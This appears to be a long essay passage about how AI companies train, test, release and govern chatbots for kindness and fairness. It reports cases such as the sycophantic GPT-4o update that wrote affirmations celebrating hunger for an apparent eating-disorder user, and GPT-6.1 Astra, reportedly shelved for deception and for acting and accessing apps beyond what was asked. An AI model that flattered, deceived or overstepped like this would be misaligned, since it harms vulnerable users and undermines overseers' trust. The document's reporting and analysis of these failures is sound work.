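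Dierking and colleagues asked the models which of two answers expressed a given view, and as training went on the models lost the ability to tell, so their failures weren't mostly refusals. In the hospital letter case, a model trained hard towards individual autonomy might start by advising every family to tell the patient everything. Later it might be unable to work out what a family that makes such decisions together would consider kind, even if the mother herself asked for that, and so couldn't be considerate to her on her own terms.

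The researchers repaired Llama models that had almost completely lost both abilities by briefly training them to recognise which answer belonged to which view. Recognition and the ability to follow either view both rose above 90% on new questions, and the models largely kept their trained defaults. The recognition questions and the instructions had similar wording, so part of the recovery may come from practice on a closely related task. Even so, it seems a company can give a model a firm default without giving up its understanding of other people.

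Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to control the default itself. The developer must choose a target for how often each view should appear, and training subtracts reward when the model departs from it. In theory, the result lies between the usual outcome and the target, and a stronger penalty moves it closer to the target. Suppose ordinary training would give one view 96% of the time and the target is 50%. If the usual outcome and the target have equal weight, the shares are in the ratio √(0.96 × 0.5) to √(0.04 × 0.5), so the favoured view appears 83% of the time. In a first trial, a model's answers moved closer to the target on one scale, while the model earned more reward on another.

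The experiments deliberately pushed models in a single direction, which commercial training doesn't do. They show that the loss can happen, but they don't measure how much of it there is in Claude or ChatGPT. Companies could measure that fairly easily. They could ask a model for its best advice from within several moral traditions, before and after post-training, and have people from those traditions judge the advice.

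### How closely finished models follow their specifications

Companies admit that their models fall short of the principles set for them. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, reports OpenAI's statement that its current models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec of October 2026. The company is exploring new training methods to help models internalise the principles. Askell and Carlsmith likewise warn that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution's ideals, and promise that Anthropic will be open about the differences, for example in the system cards published with its models.

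Some of this gap is just delay, since a model that finished training in the summer can't have learned from a document written in the autumn. But the admission makes the document harder to use as a standard. Amanda Askell told Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, that a published constitution helps people tell intended behaviour from training mistakes, and Carlsmith argues the same. That works as long as a departure from the text counts as a mistake. If a company says only that its models don't fully comply yet, it can explain away any departure as work it hasn't finished. A list of the sections that a given model doesn't meet, with test results and a date for the next check, would be more informative.

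Outsiders would also need to know more about how Anthropic uses Claude's constitution in training. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better*, which collects recommendations from about 15 AI safety staff and fellows who met the evening after the constitution was published, asks Anthropic to be more open about how it trains character. *Teaching Claude Why* provided some of that information a few months later. It also reported that models trained on the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what they themselves believe. This discrepancy remained in Claude Opus 4.5. A company that tests only whether a model can describe Claude's values will overestimate how far the model has adopted them.

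Conversations with real users give better evidence of a model's values. *Values in the Wild* (2025), an Anthropic study, analysed about 300,000 anonymised conversations in which Claude had to make some kind of judgment, and catalogued the values in its replies. Helpfulness, professionalism and transparency were among the most common. In about 28% of the conversations Claude strongly supported the values the user expressed, and in about 3% it strongly resisted them.

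Those figures describe models that Anthropic has long since replaced, and a Claude model did the classifying. They also don't show whether Claude was being kind, because strong support for a user's values could be respect or flattery. Fairness is even harder to measure by counting values in single conversations. To measure it, a company would have to compare what Claude told different people who brought similar problems.

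## Release and product decisions

A company can train a considerate model and still offer it in an unkind or unfair way. Suppose a model answers a lonely man honestly and encourages him to ring his brother, but the company puts it in an app that messages him at eleven every night to ask why he has gone quiet, and charges extra for the version that remembers his brother's name. Testing the model's replies would not reveal these problems, because they come from the app's notifications and pricing.

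### What the company optimises for

Product teams often choose between versions of a feature with an A/B test, giving each version to a random group of users and comparing the results. The winner depends on what they measure. The nightly message would probably win on time spent, but it might lose if the team asked users a month later whether the app had been good for them.

OpenAI has publicly committed not to optimise for revenue or time spent. Its own research with MIT suggests why time spent would be a bad goal. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports that the researchers analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and recruited another 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This may be because unhappy people use chatbots more, as with the companion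 apps discussed earlier. Either way, a company that measured success by time spent would count heavy use by some of its worst-off users as a success.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI keeps the commitment. The best evidence would come from A/B tests in which one version held people's attention and the other served them better. OpenAI could publish how often it chose the version that served people better. Staff targets would also be useful evidence, since a product manager whose bonus depends on daily users has a reason to ignore the commitment. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists "usage patterns" among the results its A/B tests examine, along with ratings and side-by-side preferences. Examining usage is compatible with the commitment if OpenAI treats a jump in use as a reason to investigate, but not if it counts the jump in a version's favour.

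Giving up a product that people would use heavily is also evidence of a developer's priorities. *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (Newser, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI halted its "adult mode" indefinitely because it lacked hard data on how intimate chats affect people and wanted long-term research on the subject. The article also calls the project a "side quest", so OpenAI may also have wanted to focus on other products.

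Evidence from the wording of replies is harder to interpret. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates technology for families, tested OpenAI's teen version of ChatGPT in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Media Rates ChatGPT for Teens an "Unacceptable Risk"* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, says the chatbot had largely dropped the follow-up questions that keep people talking but still used other language inviting them to stay, even in crises. OpenAI disputes the findings.

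A chatbot's invitation to keep talking can be helpful rather than manipulative. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes a model answer to someone who believes aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The answer suggests a doctor or a trusted friend, then says, "Let's keep talking." A person in that state may need company until he reaches someone. A tester could therefore count the replies that invite a distressed user to stay without helping him reach another person.

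### Protecting minors

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the full report of Common Sense Media's tests, explains that it is a collection of settings, prompts, detection programs and interface features, not a separate model. OpenAI turns these on for accounts it thinks belong to people aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) promised default safeguards on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders, reminders to take breaks, and notifications to parents in some high-risk situations. The chatbot should also avoid romantic language and not encourage emotional dependence.

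The institute ran the same tests before and after the launch, using more than 4,000 prompts. Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay. But after the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer young people to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases where it should have. Testers linked more than a dozen new accounts to parent accounts and explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, but no parent account received an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports the alert total, OpenAI's objections to the findings and the company's defence of how parents link accounts.

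OpenAI may have good reasons to wait for a pattern, since parents would learn to ignore alerts if false alarms were frequent. But parents who have switched on notifications will probably take silence to mean that nothing is wrong. If the system needs weeks of history before it sends anything, the company should tell them. The institute gets some of its funding from AI companies, including makers of products it tests, though it says it keeps editorial control.

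Protecting minors also depends on identifying them. Global News reports that OpenAI estimates users' ages from signs such as the questions they ask, rather than verifying their ages. The institute's testers registered accounts as adults and then told the chatbot they were 13. It acknowledged this, but over many days the accounts never switched to the teen version.

A stricter age-detection system would identify more children but also restrict more adults. If 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and the system identifies 90 of them but misclassifies 5% of the 900 adults, it would place 135 people in the teen version, 45 of them adults. Misclassifying only 1% of adults would reduce that 45 to 9, but the system might then miss many more children. The stricter setting is fairer if adults can easily correct the mistake, provided that a 14-year-old can't use the same process just as easily.

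The institute wants teenagers to stay off ChatGPT until it is safe for them. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) compares keeping them off it until adulthood to telling an earlier generation to avoid the internet. According to the company, nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, building skills or productivity. That is a reason to offer them a homework tool, but those teenagers may also confide in it, and the figure doesn't show how many do.

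Restricting children seems less paternalistic than restricting adults, because we already expect parents and schools to do it. But a 17-year-old has a stronger claim to privacy and choice than a 13-year-old, and notifying parents can do harm. A girl who fears her father may stop asking for help if she thinks he will find out. OpenAI says it limits what it shares with parents. It could also let a teenager name another trusted adult.

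### Adults who come to depend on a chatbot

OpenAI distinguishes healthy use from signs of exclusive attachment to the model to the detriment of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. When a user says he would rather talk to AI than to people, the company's sample reply thanks him and says the chatbot is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them". Adults may reasonably object to stronger interventions. If a widow finds an hour with a chatbot more restful than an hour with her neighbours, a company that locks her out after forty minutes is overriding a choice that harms nobody else.

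The objection is much weaker against removing features that encourage dependence. The widow loses no freedom if the app stops sending her nightly messages. The company was already steering her, and it can stop without deciding what is good for her. Reminders to take a break are more intrusive, but she can dismiss them. Hard limits need a stronger reason, such as signs of mania, because a manic person may be unable to judge how the conversation is affecting them. Even then, the limit should come with a way to reach another person, because cutting off someone's only company can also be dangerous.

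### Price, language and refusals

ChatGPT has free and paid versions, and giving paying users more isn't unfair in itself. By analogy, Rawls's concern for the least advantaged suggests checking what the free version lacks. It can leave out luxuries such as faster image generation, but it should still answer a question about a child's fever correctly. By October 2025, OpenAI was moving sensitive conversations that began on other models to safer ones. A company can extend similar protection to people who pay little or nothing by running its safety tests on every version it offers and requiring even the cheapest to meet a minimum standard.

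The same product can be worse and more expensive in some languages than in others. Models learn less from languages with little written text, and the Llama model in the compassion experiment did much worse in other languages than in English. Businesses usually pay by the token, and a sentence in Burmese can take several times as many tokens as its English equivalent. A tutoring company in Yangon may pay more than an English-language one and get worse explanations. Withholding the product until it works equally well in every language would leave Burmese pupils without it, so it may be fairer to release it with published test results for each language. But a bad answer about medicines or suicide can kill, so for those topics a minimum standard in every language is easier to justify than a warning label.

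Companies also refuse some people more than others. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes training the model to be more cautious with users flagged as potentially high risk, including by refusing them a wider range of requests that could serve good or bad purposes. Since dangerous users are rare, even an accurate system will flag mostly harmless people. If 1 user in 10,000 is dangerous, and the system catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else, then among a million users it would flag 99 dangerous people and 9,999 harmless ones.

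The harmless users who are flagged might include a chemistry teacher and a woman who repairs computer networks. Fair procedure would require OpenAI to tell them that a restriction applies and give them a way to challenge it. OpenAI would have reason not to explain exactly what triggered the flag, because dangerous users would learn from the explanation too. It could still check whether mistaken flags affect some groups more than others, such as people who write in a second language.

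### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI usually updates the models in ChatGPT by testing many small adjustments separately and then combining them. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o included changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent information, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later concluded that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

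OpenAI's automated tests of the GPT-4o update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. The Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, staff had discussed the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance, but the release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update on the strength of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease.

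The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and it wrote them.

By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. According to a copy on the company's user forum, the explanation also said OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change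 over time. The longer account followed on 2 May and described the launch as "the wrong call".

Training often goes wrong, so companies test models before release to catch mistakes. Training produced the fault in this update, but the failed decision was to launch it. OpenAI had partly trained the update to win users' approval, then relied on that approval as evidence that the update was good. A model that had learned to please people would do well in that A/B test whether or not it had become more helpful. The only warning came from the testers, whose doubts did not depend on users' approval.

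OpenAI could have delayed this launch for a few days and asked the testers to find out what felt off, even though a company can't cancel a launch every time an expert has a vague misgiving. Giving the model both sides of a quarrel, for instance, might have exposed the problem in an afternoon. OpenAI had also made the mistake more likely earlier, by not turning the Model Spec's warning about sycophancy into a test that could block a release.

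OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when A/B tests looked good and the evidence against the model was a matter of judgment. It also promised to test for sycophancy, let volunteers try models early, and announce small updates along with their known limitations. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult mental-health conversations, the August version of GPT-5 met the company's standards 27% of the time, and the October version met them 92% of the time.

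GPT-4o has since led to lawsuits, though not only because of the April update. *OpenAIがGPT-4oの迎合性への社内警告を無視して早期公開し自殺や妄想を招いたとして7件の訴訟を起こされた*, a Japanese summary of Associated Press reporting by 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, describes seven suits filed in California in November 2025 on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing them. If the allegation is true, restoring the previous version in April 2025 did not remove the danger, because that version was also GPT-4o.

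Eight American states also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the states' claims resemble ones that Meta had recently settled over teenagers and social media. Two days later Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three further cases alleging negligence. By December there were 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that the families are still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

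### The release gate that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

A release gate is a condition that a model must meet before the company releases it. In September 2026, GPT-6.1 Astra failed one of OpenAI's gates. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that people expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and had been willing to go beyond what people asked of it without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

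In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that it used its deception tests more to track progress than to block launches. Sixteen months later, deception was one reason it did not release a model it had wanted to sell, which is good evidence that its process had changed.

The decision was easier because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra that same month and still had a new model to offer. OpenAI explained the decision only in general terms, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short. A release standard for kindness will often be harder to uphold. Customers don't want an agent that deceives them or opens their apps without permission, but the users who tried the flattering GPT-4o liked it. Nobody yet knows whether OpenAI would hold back a very popular model that was honest enough but made people more dependent on it.

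Developers can also apply gates before the final launch decision. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that the forthcoming Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, it expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. GPT-6 Astra also had to pass alignment tests before OpenAI staff could use it.

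A release test for kindness or fairness needs a numerical limit that the company sets before it sees the results. For example, developers could write 500 quarrels, each told from both sides, and require that the model tell both people they were right in no more than 5% of them. If it does so in 40 of the 500, or 8%, the company delays the release. A team that set the limit afterwards, with the launch already scheduled, would be tempted to accept 8%. The company should also record who may waive the limit and publish any waiver, because the limit doesn't protect users if managers can quietly ignore it.

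### What small percentages mean at scale

Even a strict gate will miss rare faults. Suppose a model encourages someone to stop taking necessary medication in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. A test of 1,000 random conversations would have a 90% chance of containing no example (0.9999 to the power of 1,000). Developers would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing one, and a grader would have to recognise it. At 100 million conversations a day, the fault would occur about 10,000 times daily.

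That volume is realistic. Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds* reports 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week in mid-2025, or about 2.6 billion a day. If conversations averaged 25 messages or fewer, ChatGPT alone was handling over 100 million conversations a day.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated what percentage of its users show signs of crisis or heavy emotional reliance in a given week. Platformer converted the percentages into numbers of people, using the 800 million who then used ChatGPT each week. By September 2026 OpenAI claimed more than a billion weekly users, so the last column shows how many people the same percentages would represent with that larger user base.

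| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | At 800 million users | At 1 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

The rows can't be added to get a total, because one person can show several signs. The rates may have changed in the past year. When OpenAI published them, it warned that small differences in how it detects such rare conversations could change the figures considerably. If its system wrongly flagged 3 in every 10,000 users as showing signs of psychosis or mania, more than 40% of the 0.07% would be mistakes. The system could also have missed people whose signs were less obvious.

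The figures do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. In any group of a billion people, many will be thinking about suicide, and some will tell a chatbot. But the company has to make sure ChatGPT responds well to them, whatever the cause of their distress. If it responded badly to only 1% of the 1.5 million who show suicidal intent, that would be 15,000 people every week.

OpenAI reported that its October update cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% in those showing emotional reliance. It didn't publish the rates before or after the update. A 65% cut could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, and at OpenAI's scale the difference is tens of thousands of people. Readers can't infer the rates from its published test scores, because OpenAI deliberately chose difficult conversations for those tests.

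### What to watch after release

Some harms are visible only across several messages. A question about the height of a bridge is usually ordinary, but it may signal a risk of suicide if the user mentioned saying goodbye to a friend an hour earlier. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists long conversations among the situations where the company's safeguards needed strengthening.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes an attempt to make such connections across separate chats. A model writes short notes about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT uses them for a limited time if a serious concern arises. In tests with GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. Reviewers scored the notes 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors.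 An error could make the chatbot guarded with someone who was never in danger, and people who don't know about a note can't correct it.

Automatic monitoring still needs people to investigate what it finds. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review. A detection system protects few people if nobody reads its warnings in time, so the number of reviewers should grow with the number of warnings. Reading private conversations is intrusive, which is a reason to limit it to serious danger and tell users that it happens.

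To monitor fairness, the company would have to compare replies across languages, price tiers and groups of users, and look at who complains. It should also look at who has stopped using the product, because people the chatbot repeatedly refuses or misunderstands may leave without complaining.

### When to withdraw a model

OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update far better than it had released it. It still had the previous version, and it used new instructions to reduce the harm while it restored that version, which took longer. But the update had reached all users within two days. If OpenAI had released it to 1% of 500 million weekly users and waited until Sunday, 5 million people would have received it instead of hundreds of millions.

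A company can decide in advance when it would withdraw a model, for example if the model praises plans to stop medication more than twice as often as its predecessor. Staff who notice a problem then don't have to argue about whether it is serious enough to justify withdrawal. For a rare and severe harm, a few confirmed cases may be enough, even before there is enough data to estimate a reliable rate.

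Withdrawing a model can also hurt people, especially those who depend on it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost something like a friend, and the company restored the old model for paying subscribers within days. Their distress was a reason to give notice and help them through the change, but not to keep a harmful model indefinitely, since the attachment may have been part of the harm. A dangerous fault may leave no time for notice, but a company can still explain what has changed and why.

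When a developer lets anyone download a model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, it can later publish a corrected version but can't recall the copies people already have. Companies that release models this way therefore have to find the faults before release or accept that some users will keep encountering them for years.

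## What leaders are responsible for

A man tells a chatbot that his heart tablets make him miserable and that he wants to stop taking them. It praises him for listening to his body, and a week later he is in hospital. Several people contributed to this, and each can truthfully say that their part was small. Raters preferred agreeable replies, a developer trained the model on their choices, and a product manager asked for a friendlier tone. A tester felt uneasy but filed no report, and an executive approved the launch.

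The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about public officials. He rejected automatically blaming whoever is at the top, because that person may have had no way to know about the harm or prevent it. He also rejected blaming only the organisation, because then no individual has to answer for the harm. Thompson would ask whether each person's acts or omissions contributed to it, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them. On this view, several people can be responsible for the same harm, and identifying another doesn't excuse the others.

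Leaders are usually most to blame under these questions because of what they control. The executive set the target that made a friendlier tone attractive, decided how many testers to hire, and had the last chance to stop the launch. Ignorance is a weaker excuse for leaders because they decide which reports reach them. Compulsion is also a weaker excuse for them. A developer on a work visa who would have to leave the country if she lost her job has a partial excuse that the chief executive lacks.

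Leaders are also better placed to see how small risks add up. Suppose six teams each make a change that has a 5% chance of making the chatbot noticeably more flattering. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one change does so is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. Each team can say that its own change was 95% safe, but only someone with authority over all six can decide that 26% is too high. OpenAI's GPT-4o update likewise combined changes that each looked beneficial alone.

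### What Altman and Amodei have said

In September 2025 the broadcaster Tucker Carlson asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to name the people who decide what ChatGPT treats as right and wrong. In the transcript published by Scraps from the Loft, *The Altman-Carlson Interview*, Altman declined to name them and said Carlson should hold him accountable, because he or the board can overrule their decisions. Altman also said he worries less about getting the big moral questions wrong than about small changes in ChatGPT's behaviour, which probably affect hundreds of millions of people (Fortune, 2025).

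Altman deserves credit for taking the blame and shielding his staff from harassment. But accountability also requires someone who can demand an explanation and impose a consequence. OpenAI's board tried to do that in November 2023 by dismissing Altman, but most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. It is unclear who could hold him to account now if the staff and investors were on his side.

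Altman told Carlson that he doesn't impose his own morality, and that ChatGPT should reflect something like a weighted average of humanity's moral view. Somebody still has to choose the weights, and some questions can't be averaged. If a third of families would want the chatbot to leave the prognosis out of the hospital letter, the chatbot still has to either include it or leave it out. When Carlson asked whether he would accept an AI as opposed to gay marriage as he said most Africans are, Altman said individual users should be free to hold that view without the AI telling them they are immoral. That is a respectable liberal principle, but Altman didn't get it by averaging the world's opinions. A year later, he himself asked "aligned to whose values?" in an interview quoted in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026).

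Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has more often said that such decisions shouldn't be his. In November 2025, he told CBS News that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions. When the interviewer asked who had elected him and Altman, he answered "No one" (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026, he said that power had become concentrated "almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026). In November, after Axios reported that some people at Anthropic thought humanity should hand some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, he denied wanting to surrender human free will and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

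In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) replied that nobody voted for what the AI companies are building, and nobody would if given the chance. It's true that nobody voted for it, and Amodei has more or less conceded this, but the claim that nobody would is a guess. Amodei's discomfort doesn't reduce his power or his responsibility for using it, even if he acquired that power by luck. Until a legislature takes over some of these decisions, a leader who believes they aren't rightly his can at least make them easy for other people to inspect and reverse.

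### Why principles and ethics staff change little

Companies often respond to such concerns by publishing principles. The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) that this would achieve little. He compared AI development with medicine because many AI guidelines resemble the principles of medical ethics. Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health and owe the patient legal duties, while developers work for companies whose interests may conflict with those of users. Medicine also has a long professional history that makes its principles more specific, and tested ways to apply them. Doctors who ignore these principles can lose their licence to practise, whereas AI developers don't need a licence.

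Mittelstadt argued by comparison and didn't measure the effects of principles. AI companies have since written much more detailed documents than the ones he had in mind. A specification helps put principles into practice, but it doesn't create a professional licence that can be revoked.

One experiment supports his pessimism. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 students and 105 professional software developers a series of workplace ethical dilemmas. They showed some participants the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body. The code made no significant difference to participants' decisions. Those shown the code saw it only briefly and the dilemmas were hypothetical, so years of training and enforcement might still have an effect.

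Hiring people to work on ethics doesn't help much either if they have no authority. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and two co-authors interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These workers described companies in which official policy had little connection with what teams did. Launch dates took priority over their concerns. Managers rewarded measurable results, which ethics work had difficulty producing. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships that ethics staff relied on. Raising problems was personally risky, especially for people from marginalised backgrounds.

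Interviews can't establish how common this is, and people with a grievance may be more willing to talk. But the same year, David Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21 across five continents, and found something similar. Even relatively powerful software engineers often couldn't resolve their ethical concerns because of company incentives and their own insecurity.

In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how well they had kept their voluntary AI commitments to the White House, using only public information. The average company earned about half of the available points, and 11 earned none for protecting model weights from theft. Some companies may do more than they disclose, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments.

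Leaders can also rewrite the principles. OpenAI's 2018 charter was mainly about safety and long-term risk. According to heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles Altman published in April 2026 give more space to prosperity and to preventing a few companies from holding too much power, though OpenAI has itself become one of the industry's most powerful companies. A company may have good reasons to change its principles. If it identifies and explains every change, outsiders can judge whether the reasons are good or whether it dropped a promise because keeping it had become inconvenient.

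### Targets, money and the power to stop a release

Suppose a team has a target of raising daily use by 3%, but daily use falls by 2% after it builds a version of the chatbot that tells people when they are wrong. The team has followed the specification and missed its target by five percentage points. Its leader could have prevented this by setting a target for users' wellbeing, with a limit on how far daily use may fall. Leaders should protect fairness in the same way. If a product team has to pay for better data about a badly served group out of its own budget, it has a reason not to look for the problem. The best sign that a company's targets don't discourage kindness or fairness is that people who accepted lower numbers for the sake of either still get their bonuses and promotions.

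Testing may take more staff time than leaders expect. To be fairly sure of catching a fault that occurs in one of every 10,000 conversations, a company has to check 30,000 of them. At five minutes each, that takes 2,500 hours, or 21 people working full time for three weeks, and it covers only one language. AI graders are much cheaper, but people have to check the graders. A leader who approves a list of tests and a launch date three weeks away, without assigning the 21 people, has in effect decided to skip some of the tests. Outsiders can tell that a company funds testing properly if it moves the launch date when the tests overrun.

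Someone also needs the power to stop a release, and that person shouldn't report to whoever is in charge of the launch. They may become too cautious, because people will blame them for a harmful release but rarely for the help that users missed during a delay. Requiring written reasons and a date for reconsidering the decision would limit this. The chief executive may keep the right to overrule a stop, as long as the board sees each case. The power is real if someone has used it against a product the company badly wanted to sell, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

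### Dissent and the resignations of 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought their safety work was inadequate given the competitive pressure on it, but Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon didn't call it fake. Coxon also believed that private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to build AI that can improve itself.

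Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He personally estimated the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at above 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He kept his job after writing this, which suggests that Anthropic tolerates a good deal of dissent. It is weaker evidence about how the company would treat a junior employee with the same opinion.

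David Robinson, who had helped draft OpenAI's framework for severe risks and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, left the company a few weeks later. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) summarises his argument that OpenAI relies on releasing systems and strengthening safeguards once problems emerge. Robinson wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures get bigger as the systems become more capable. He wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

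OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it is improving security, monitoring and its work with outside testers. The shelved model supports the first claim. But all of this could be true and Robinson could still be right that the company rushes from one launch to the next with too little care.

His argument is strongest for disasters that a company can't undo. Some failures of kindness appear only after weeks of ordinary use, as in the three-week trial of the flattering chatbot. Planning can't reveal all of these beforehand, so a company will learn about them partly by trial and error. It can still run the trial on a few thousand informed volunteers before exposing a billion unwitting users.

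Both men were writing mainly about catastrophe, but leaders who punish warnings about one danger will hear fewer about the others. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) mentions a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Nobody has reported a link between the dismissals and Robinson's departure, and a company is entitled to dismiss people who leak its secrets. But colleagues who don't know the facts may conclude that keeping quiet is safer. An independent review could show them whether the researchers' opinions played any part in the dismissals.

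The law protects only some dissent. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, shields certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. An employee who reports that a chatbot is making lonely people lonelier would have to rely on other laws or the company's own rules for protection. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven leading companies that had published its full whistleblowing policy. Other good signs are that staff can reach the board without going through their managers, and that people who objected to a launch are still at the company two years later.

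### Publishing failures and accepting outside checks

In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) calls for stricter rules on reporting safety incidents and near misses. Aviation shows why near misses are worth reporting. American pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, and the regulator generally waives the penalty if the violation was unintentional. Airlines therefore learn from errors that hurt nobody. At an AI company, a near miss might be a tester discovering the day before launch that a model flatters users. If the company reported it, other companies could check their own models for the same fault.

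Lawyers may advise against publishing failures, because people who sue the company can quote the admission. But if the company stays silent, users bear the harm because they go on trusting a faulty product. A leader meets the duty to disclose if the company reports failures before a journalist or a court forces it to, and gives the failure rates before and after the repair.

Outsiders also need a way to find what the company hasn't noticed or would rather not report. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members at METR, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, access much like an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. It gives its other evaluators less access. In November OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works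 within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

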